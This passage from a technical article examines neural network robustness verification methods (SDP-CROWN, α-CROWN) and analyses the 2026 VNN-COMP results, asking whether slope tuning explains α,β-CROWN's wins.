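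Even a much cruder method, which multiplies the layers' Lipschitz constants to bound how far the output can move, did better than α-CROWN on these networks. On ConvLarge, a photo classifier with about 65,000 neurons, it certified 47.5% of images, compared with 2.5% for α-CROWN.

### Keeping the tilt of the ellipsoid

SDP-CROWN loses much of its advantage on networks that are not trained to have a small Lipschitz constant, which is most networks. If two neurons have similar weights, their pre-activations rise and fall together, so the reachable set is a narrow, tilted ellipse. An axis-aligned ellipse has to be much wider to contain it.

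The 2026 successor, affine-image SDP-CROWN, keeps the tilted set by describing it as the image of the previous layer's set under the weights. The exact calculation would again require a large semidefinite constraint, so the method replaces that constraint with a stricter condition on the sums of the matrix's rows. This condition is easier to compute and has its own tunable scaling.

It also tunes all the coefficients of the linear bound freely, including the slopes of the upper lines. α-CROWN can leave those slopes fixed because the line joining the two ends of the ReLU's graph is always the best upper line over a full interval. Over a smaller set, another line may be better, and SDP-CROWN lost some tightness because it inherited α-CROWN's slopes.

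The table gives the percentage of images that each method certified for a ball of the stated radius. The first nine networks have small Lipschitz constants and the last five do not. Only β-CROWN and the version marked "with splits" use branch and bound, with a limit of 150 seconds per instance.

| Network | Radius | α-CROWN | β-CROWN | SDP-CROWN | Affine-image | Affine-image with splits | Upper limit |
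|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, digits | 1.0 | 1.5 | 39 | 32.5 | 44 | 49.5 | 50.5 |
| ConvSmall, digits | 0.3 | 0 | 16.5 | 81.5 | 84 | 84.5 | 84.5 |
| ConvLarge, digits | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 79.5 | 82.5 | 82.5 | 84 |
| CNN-A, photos | 24/255 | 7.5 | 20 | 49 | 51.5 | 54 | 55.5 |
| CNN-B, photos | 24/255 | 0 | 3 | 49.5 | 52.5 | 58 | 59.5 |
| CNN-C, photos | 24/255 | 24.5 | 35.5 | 42.5 | 45 | 45.5 | 47 |
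| ConvSmall, photos | 24/255 | 6 | 18 | 43.5 | 47.5 | 51 | 52.5 |
| ConvDeep, photos | 24/255 | 22.5 | 30.5 | 45.5 | 47.5 | 49.5 | 50 |
| ConvLarge, photos | 8/255 | 2.5 | 6 | 63.5 | 66.5 | 70.5 | 72.5 |
| CNN-small NOR, digits | 0.15 | 3 | 29.5 | 42 | 69 | 86.5 | 98 |
| CNN-small ADV, digits | 0.25 | 0 | 2.5 | 33 | 90.5 | 96.5 | 98.5 |
| CNN-small NOR, photos | 8/255 | 5 | 24 | 34.5 | 51.5 | 61.5 | 75.5 |
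| CNN-A-Adv, photos | 32/255 | 0.5 | 12.5 | 9 | 39.5 | 49 | 63.5 |
| CNN-A-Adv4, photos | 32/255 | 0.5 | 12.5 | 14.5 | 37.5 | 42 | 53 |

On the first nine networks, the newer method used the same enclosing ball as SDP-CROWN because that ball was already nearly tight. Its gains of 2 to 11.5 percentage points over SDP-CROWN on these networks therefore come from freer coefficients, which reduce the functional loss. On the last five networks, it used the tilted set in the first layer only, and the gains rose to between 17 and 57.5 points. The freer coefficients account for part of these larger gains too.

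The results for CNN-A-Adv show how much the shape of the allowed set matters. Wang and colleagues tested the same network with a box of radius 2/255. The box was the harder test for the network, since attacks left at most 50% of images to certify, compared with 63.5% for the ball. But joint tuning certified 36% of images for the box, while α-CROWN certified only 0.5% for the ball.

The tighter bounds take longer to compute. On CNN-A-Adv, α-CROWN averaged 2.5 seconds per image and the affine-image method averaged 24.6, or 49 with splits. β-CROWN averaged 122 seconds and certified about a quarter as many images as the affine-image method with splits. To limit the time splitting takes, the affine-image method computes its slowest term once, before the first split, and keeps that term's multipliers fixed in every sub-domain.

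Splitting is necessary even with the tilted set. In the two-copy network, that set is exactly the diagonal z₁ = z₂, but the affine-image formula still gives −1/2 at best because it allows the two ReLUs to output different values at x = 0.

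## Results in the verification competitions

Most of the results so far come from researchers who tested their own software. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), held every year since 2020, is a more independent source because the organizers run all the tools themselves.

### Rules and scoring

An instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a benchmark is a set of related instances. All networks use the ONNX file format, and all properties use VNN-LIB. Each team picks one of three types of Amazon cloud machine that cost the same to rent. Two have a graphics processor, and the third has 64 virtual processor cores instead.

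Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe the scoring in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. A tool gets 10 points for proving a property or finding a valid counterexample, gets none for "unknown" or a timeout, and loses 150 for an incorrect result. The organizers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100, and add up these scores. A benchmark with 12 instances therefore counts as much as one with 1,080. Since 2025, finishing early has earned no extra points.

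The organizers can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but tools don't have to submit checkable proofs. A claim that a property holds earns points unless a valid counterexample is found. In 2026 this rule helped SobolBox, a tool that estimates a network's output range by sampling and optimization, get full marks on two benchmarks, even though its developer calls its positive verdicts "high-confidence but unsound". The "proofs" counted below are also unrefuted claims, although α-CROWN and its relatives use a sound method to reach them.

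### α,β-CROWN's first places

α,β-CROWN has won every edition since 2021, and it has used tuned slopes throughout. In *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021), its developers describe joint tuning of the intermediate and output bounds, followed by branch and bound with β-CROWN. They used no linear programming solver to tighten bounds, because joint tuning could already do better than a typical verifier of that kind.

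The team kept slope tuning in later years and added other techniques. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) describes the team's 2022 entry, which added cutting planes. These are linear inequalities that the real network always satisfies but the relaxed one may violate, so adding them tightens the relaxation. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) reports that the team extended branching from ReLUs to general nonlinear functions in 2023. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) includes a further method, BICCOS, which derives cutting planes from the branching.

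Clip-and-Verify followed in 2025. The developers say in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, that it can more than halve both the problem size and the running time on networks that certify the stability of a controller. For small networks, the verifier also uses mixed integer programming, with intermediate bounds from α-CROWN.

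The runner-up in 2024 and 2025 was NeuralSAT, which also tunes slopes. LeCates and Wu point out that both tools get α-CROWN from the same library, auto_LiRPA. NeuralSAT differs mainly in its search, which comes from solvers for logical formulas. When a combination of ReLU states leads to a contradiction, NeuralSAT records the cause and avoids repeating it. Its developers say its settings don't need to be adjusted for each benchmark.

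PyRAT took third place in 2025 with a different kind of bound. It encloses the values each layer can produce in zonotopes, which are symmetric shapes with flat sides. It carries these shapes forward through the network and keeps track of dependencies between neurons. Its developers' description mentions splitting and graphics processors but no slope tuning.

### The 2026 ranking

In 2026 the regular track had 3,373 instances across 24 benchmarks, so the highest possible score was 2,400. The table shows the top four tools and SuperSimple, which came ninth of 13.

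| Tool | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples | Incorrect results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

α,β-CROWN had the best score, alone or tied, on 21 of the 24 benchmarks. It also won the extended track, a set of six benchmarks that fewer teams had voted for, with 600 points to Vibecheck's 574.

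Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created Vibecheck, a new verifier, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and Bak published an account of it that July. Vibecheck combines α-CROWN-style slope tuning with zonotopes, mixed integer programming, branch and bound on a graphics processor and several other methods. It proved 98% as many properties as α,β-CROWN, so a small team with an AI system could nearly match software developed over more than five years. But Vibecheck shares so many methods with α,β-CROWN that its success doesn't show which of them matter.

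α,β-CROWN's lead over second-placed Vibecheck had little to do with relaxation slopes. Of the 65.4 points between them, 38.9 came from the traffic-sign benchmark, where no tool proved any property and α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples to Vibecheck's 22. On SoundnessBench, which contains counterexamples that are deliberately hard to find, α,β-CROWN solved 59 of 60 instances and Vibecheck solved 53, but Vibecheck scored 17 points more because α,β-CROWN received a 150-point penalty, before rescaling, for its one incorrect result.

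Penalties also decided third place. NeuralSAT proved 53 more properties than PyRAT, but 86 incorrect results on SafeNLP and 8 on SoundnessBench reduced its score on both benchmarks to zero. Without those penalties, it would have gained about 140 points and finished ahead of PyRAT.

### α-CROWN without splitting

SuperSimple, a baseline written by Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organizers, shows more directly what tuned slopes can do. It first looks for a counterexample by gradient descent. If that fails, it tries to prove the property with CROWN and then with α-CROWN, both from auto_LiRPA. If the bound is still inconclusive, it returns "unknown" rather than splitting the problem.

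This short procedure solved 1,551 instances, compared with α,β-CROWN's 3,164. In 1,007 of them, 662 from SafeNLP, the attack found a counterexample, which needs no certified bounds. The other 544 were proofs, 27% of α,β-CROWN's 1,982.

The organizers omit a tool from a benchmark's results if it timed out on every instance, and SuperSimple has results on only 16 of the 24 benchmarks. The next table covers those 16, ordered by SuperSimple's share of α,β-CROWN's proofs.

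| Benchmark | Proofs, SuperSimple | Proofs, α,β-CROWN | Counterexamples, SuperSimple | Counterexamples, α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalBeWare, malware | 120 | 121 | 29 | 29 |
| CORA, images | 21 | 25 | 126 | 127 |
| Dist Shift, sheared digits | 53 | 64 | 8 | 8 |
| SoundnessBench, verifier tests | 11 | 14 | 0 | 45 |
| SAT ReLU, verifier tests | 31 | 50 | 34 | 50 |
| ACAS Xu, collision avoidance | 54 | 139 | 38 | 47 |
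| SafeNLP, sentences | 161 | 418 | 662 | 662 |
| ReluSplitter, altered networks | 28 | 96 | 24 | 24 |
| ML4ACOPF, power grids | 17 | 62 | 0 | 6 |
| LinearizeNN, controllers | 14 | 59 | 1 | 1 |
| NN4Sys, computer systems | 26 | 194 | 0 | 0 |
| YOLO, object detection | 8 | 66 | 0 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet, photos | 0 | 139 | 35 | 38 |
| CIFAR-100, photos | 0 | 127 | 33 | 33 |
| Challenging Certified Training, photos | 0 | 27 | 11 | 11 |
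| Cersyve, control certificates | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 544 | 1,607 | 1,007 | 1,087 |

SuperSimple found 93% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN on these benchmarks, but only 34% as many proofs.

On MalBeWare, SuperSimple proved all but one of the 121 properties that α,β-CROWN proved, using bounds without splitting. But the benchmark was easy for other methods too. PyRAT proved 118 of the properties, and CORA, another tool based on zonotopes, proved 116. Kaulen suggests that a benchmark has little value for measuring further progress when a baseline solves nearly all of it.

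A tool can score well while proving few properties. SuperSimple scored 96.7 out of 100 on the CORA benchmark, but it found counterexamples for 126 of the 147 instances it solved. On SafeNLP it scored 76.2, although it proved fewer than two fifths as many properties as α,β-CROWN.

ReluSplitter is the benchmark most directly relevant to the relaxation. It includes existing networks and versions of them rewritten to make stable neurons unstable without changing any output. The truth of each property therefore stays the same, but the verifier has more ReLUs to relax. SuperSimple found all 24 counterexamples but only 28 of the 96 proofs.

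### How much of the gap comes from the setup

Some of SuperSimple's zeros are probably due to its hardware. It ran on the machine without a graphics processor, whereas α,β-CROWN had one with 24 GB of memory. CIFAR-100 allowed about 100 seconds per instance, and in LeCates and Wu's tests auto_LiRPA's α-CROWN took longer than that on average without a graphics processor. SuperSimple may therefore have run out of time before computing any tuned bound. The same could be true of TinyImageNet, which had the same time limit.

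The zero on Challenging Certified Training is also weak evidence, because a method without search was unlikely to do well on those instances. Kaulen chose them by how long α,β-CROWN took on each one. On 36 of the 60, it had either taken more than 100 seconds or timed out at 1,000 seconds.

α,β-CROWN proved 375 properties on the eight benchmarks where SuperSimple has no results. The cause there may be an unsupported operation or a problem with the setup instead of loose bounds. On Metaroom, for example, auto_LiRPA finished nearly every instance in LeCates and Wu's tests, even on processor cores. If SuperSimple had matched α,β-CROWN on all eight, it would have had 919 proofs, which is still only 46% of the winner's total.

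The comparison is fairer on benchmarks where processor cores are fast enough. LeCates and Wu's average times for auto_LiRPA were under 10 seconds on ACAS Xu, Cersyve, CORA, LinearizeNN, MalBeWare, SafeNLP and SAT ReLU, and the competition allowed between 20 seconds and 15 minutes. On these seven benchmarks, SuperSimple proved 401 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 818. Bounds without splitting therefore proved about half as many properties as the full verifier, and slow hardware is unlikely to explain the difference.

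All 14 of SuperSimple's incorrect results were on SAT ReLU. The organizers count missing and invalid counterexamples as incorrect, so these need not be false proofs. A counterexample on this benchmark is valid only if every input entry is exactly 0 or 1, and an attack by gradient descent could easily produce entries that are slightly off. The errors reduced SuperSimple's score on SAT ReLU from 65 to 0, but its overall rank would have been the same without them.

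### What tuning contributed to SuperSimple's proofs

SuperSimple runs plain CROWN before it tunes any slopes, and the results combine the proofs from both stages. The 544 proofs are therefore an upper limit on what tuning contributed, since CROWN may have proved some of those properties without it.

The contribution may have been small on SafeNLP, which supplied 161 of those proofs, because two other tools proved about as many properties there. n2v, which encloses the possible outputs with several kinds of sets, also proved 161. Agate, a prototype that uses basic interval bounds and splits the input box, proved 162. If these are largely the same properties, most of them could be proved with much cruder bounds.

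Each SafeNLP network has a single hidden layer of 128 ReLUs, so joint tuning has nothing to improve and gradient ascent cannot get stuck in a poor local optimum. If SuperSimple's ascent came close to the best slopes, almost all of the 257 properties that only α,β-CROWN proved would have required splitting or a tighter relaxation rather than further tuning.

On networks with few inputs, splitting matters more than slope tuning. On ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, PyRAT and nnenum each proved 139 properties, as many as α,β-CROWN, though neither is described as tuning slopes. SuperSimple proved 54. On LinearizeNN, which has four inputs, PyRAT, nnenum, CORA and NNV each proved 59 properties and SuperSimple proved 14.

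α,β-CROWN may not have tuned slopes on ACAS Xu at all, since the configuration file that MathWorks reproduces for these networks selects plain CROWN. If the team used the same setting in the competition, its perfect score on that benchmark came from splitting and other techniques.

### Does slope tuning explain the wins?

The winning tool has tuned slopes in each of the last six years, and the runner-up has in each of the last three. These results don't establish that slope tuning wins competitions, because the tools that tune slopes also differ from the others in many ways, some of which have large effects.

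*Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) tests a new branching rule that chooses α,β-CROWN's first few splits before an existing rule takes over. On six sets of image classification problems, the new rule either solved more instances or took less time. It solved the same number of instances whether it chose one, five or ten splits, so changing even the first split had an effect.

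*Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) adds a logic solver to α,β-CROWN that records, during the search, how fixing one ReLU's state determines the states of others. The method uses α-CROWN to find these implications. On four photo benchmarks, with networks of 14 to 32 million parameters, the addition increased the number of proofs and reduced the average time. Looking for implications took at most 6% of the running time.

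In the same experiment, α,β-CROWN's initial attack found every counterexample on all four benchmarks before branching began. In the 2026 competition, counterexamples made up 37% of the instances that α,β-CROWN solved. A counterexample earns as many points as a proof, so a tool with a good attack and mediocre bounds can still do well.

Graphics processors may make tight bounds less necessary. Li and colleagues note that α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands of sub-domains at once, and that coarse bounds may be enough when each sub-domain is tiny. The effect depends on the network. In the 2021 ablation on photo classifiers, batching without tuned slopes was slower than the older verifier BaBSR.

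Cutting planes and mixed integer programming also contribute to α,β-CROWN's results. Both can prove properties that no choice of slopes can prove without splitting. The competition runs the whole program, so the scores don't show which component completed a given proof.

Teams also set their tools' parameters, and α,β-CROWN has many, including the number of ascent steps, the batch size and the branching rule. Choosing them well is difficult enough that Kaulen and Hoos wrote a 2026 paper, *Automated Algorithm Configuration of α,β-CROWN*, on doing it automatically. Ladner and colleagues cite the complexity of configuration as one reason for having a simple baseline, and one of their ideas for future competitions is less tool tuning. A team that knows its own software well may score higher than a newcomer with the same algorithms.

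Tools that support more kinds of network can earn a higher total score. Bright, a newer verifier from the University of Kent, implements bounding techniques from the α-CROWN and β-CROWN papers. It came seventh with 1000.5 points, but it entered only 11 benchmarks and averaged 91 points on each.

Comparing Bright with PyRAT on only those 11 benchmarks removes the advantage of wider support. PyRAT's scores on them total 995.4, almost the same as Bright's. PyRAT proved 1,112 properties and Bright 1,026, though most of PyRAT's lead came from SafeNLP. Bright did better on SAT ReLU and on TinyImageNet, where it proved 104 properties to PyRAT's 75. Tuned slopes do not guarantee a lead over a good verifier that uses another type of bound, at least in software still under development.

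Ladner and colleagues conclude from the 2026 results that the best tools combine linear bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound, but they don't single out slope tuning. The top two tools both fit their description.

### A comparison that would isolate the slopes

A small change to SuperSimple could help answer part of the question. If it recorded whether CROWN or α-CROWN completed each proof, the counts would show how many more properties are proved by tuning the slopes when there is no splitting. On a machine with a graphics processor, the test could also include the large photo networks.

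Measuring the effect of slope optimization inside a full verifier would require several versions of α,β-CROWN with the same attack, branching rule, cutting planes and hardware. One version would keep CROWN's fixed slopes, another would tune only the output slopes, and a third would also tune the intermediate bounds. All would have the same time limit, so that the comparison accounts for the verifier examining more sub-domains per second with fixed slopes. Proofs and counterexamples should be counted separately.

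The developers chose batch sizes and branching parameters for a verifier that tunes its slopes, so these settings may work poorly with fixed slopes. Each version should therefore get its own automated search for settings, with the same computing budget and on instances outside the final test. The 2021 ablation came close to the first of these comparisons, but it covered three small photo classifiers and a verifier without cutting planes or clipping.
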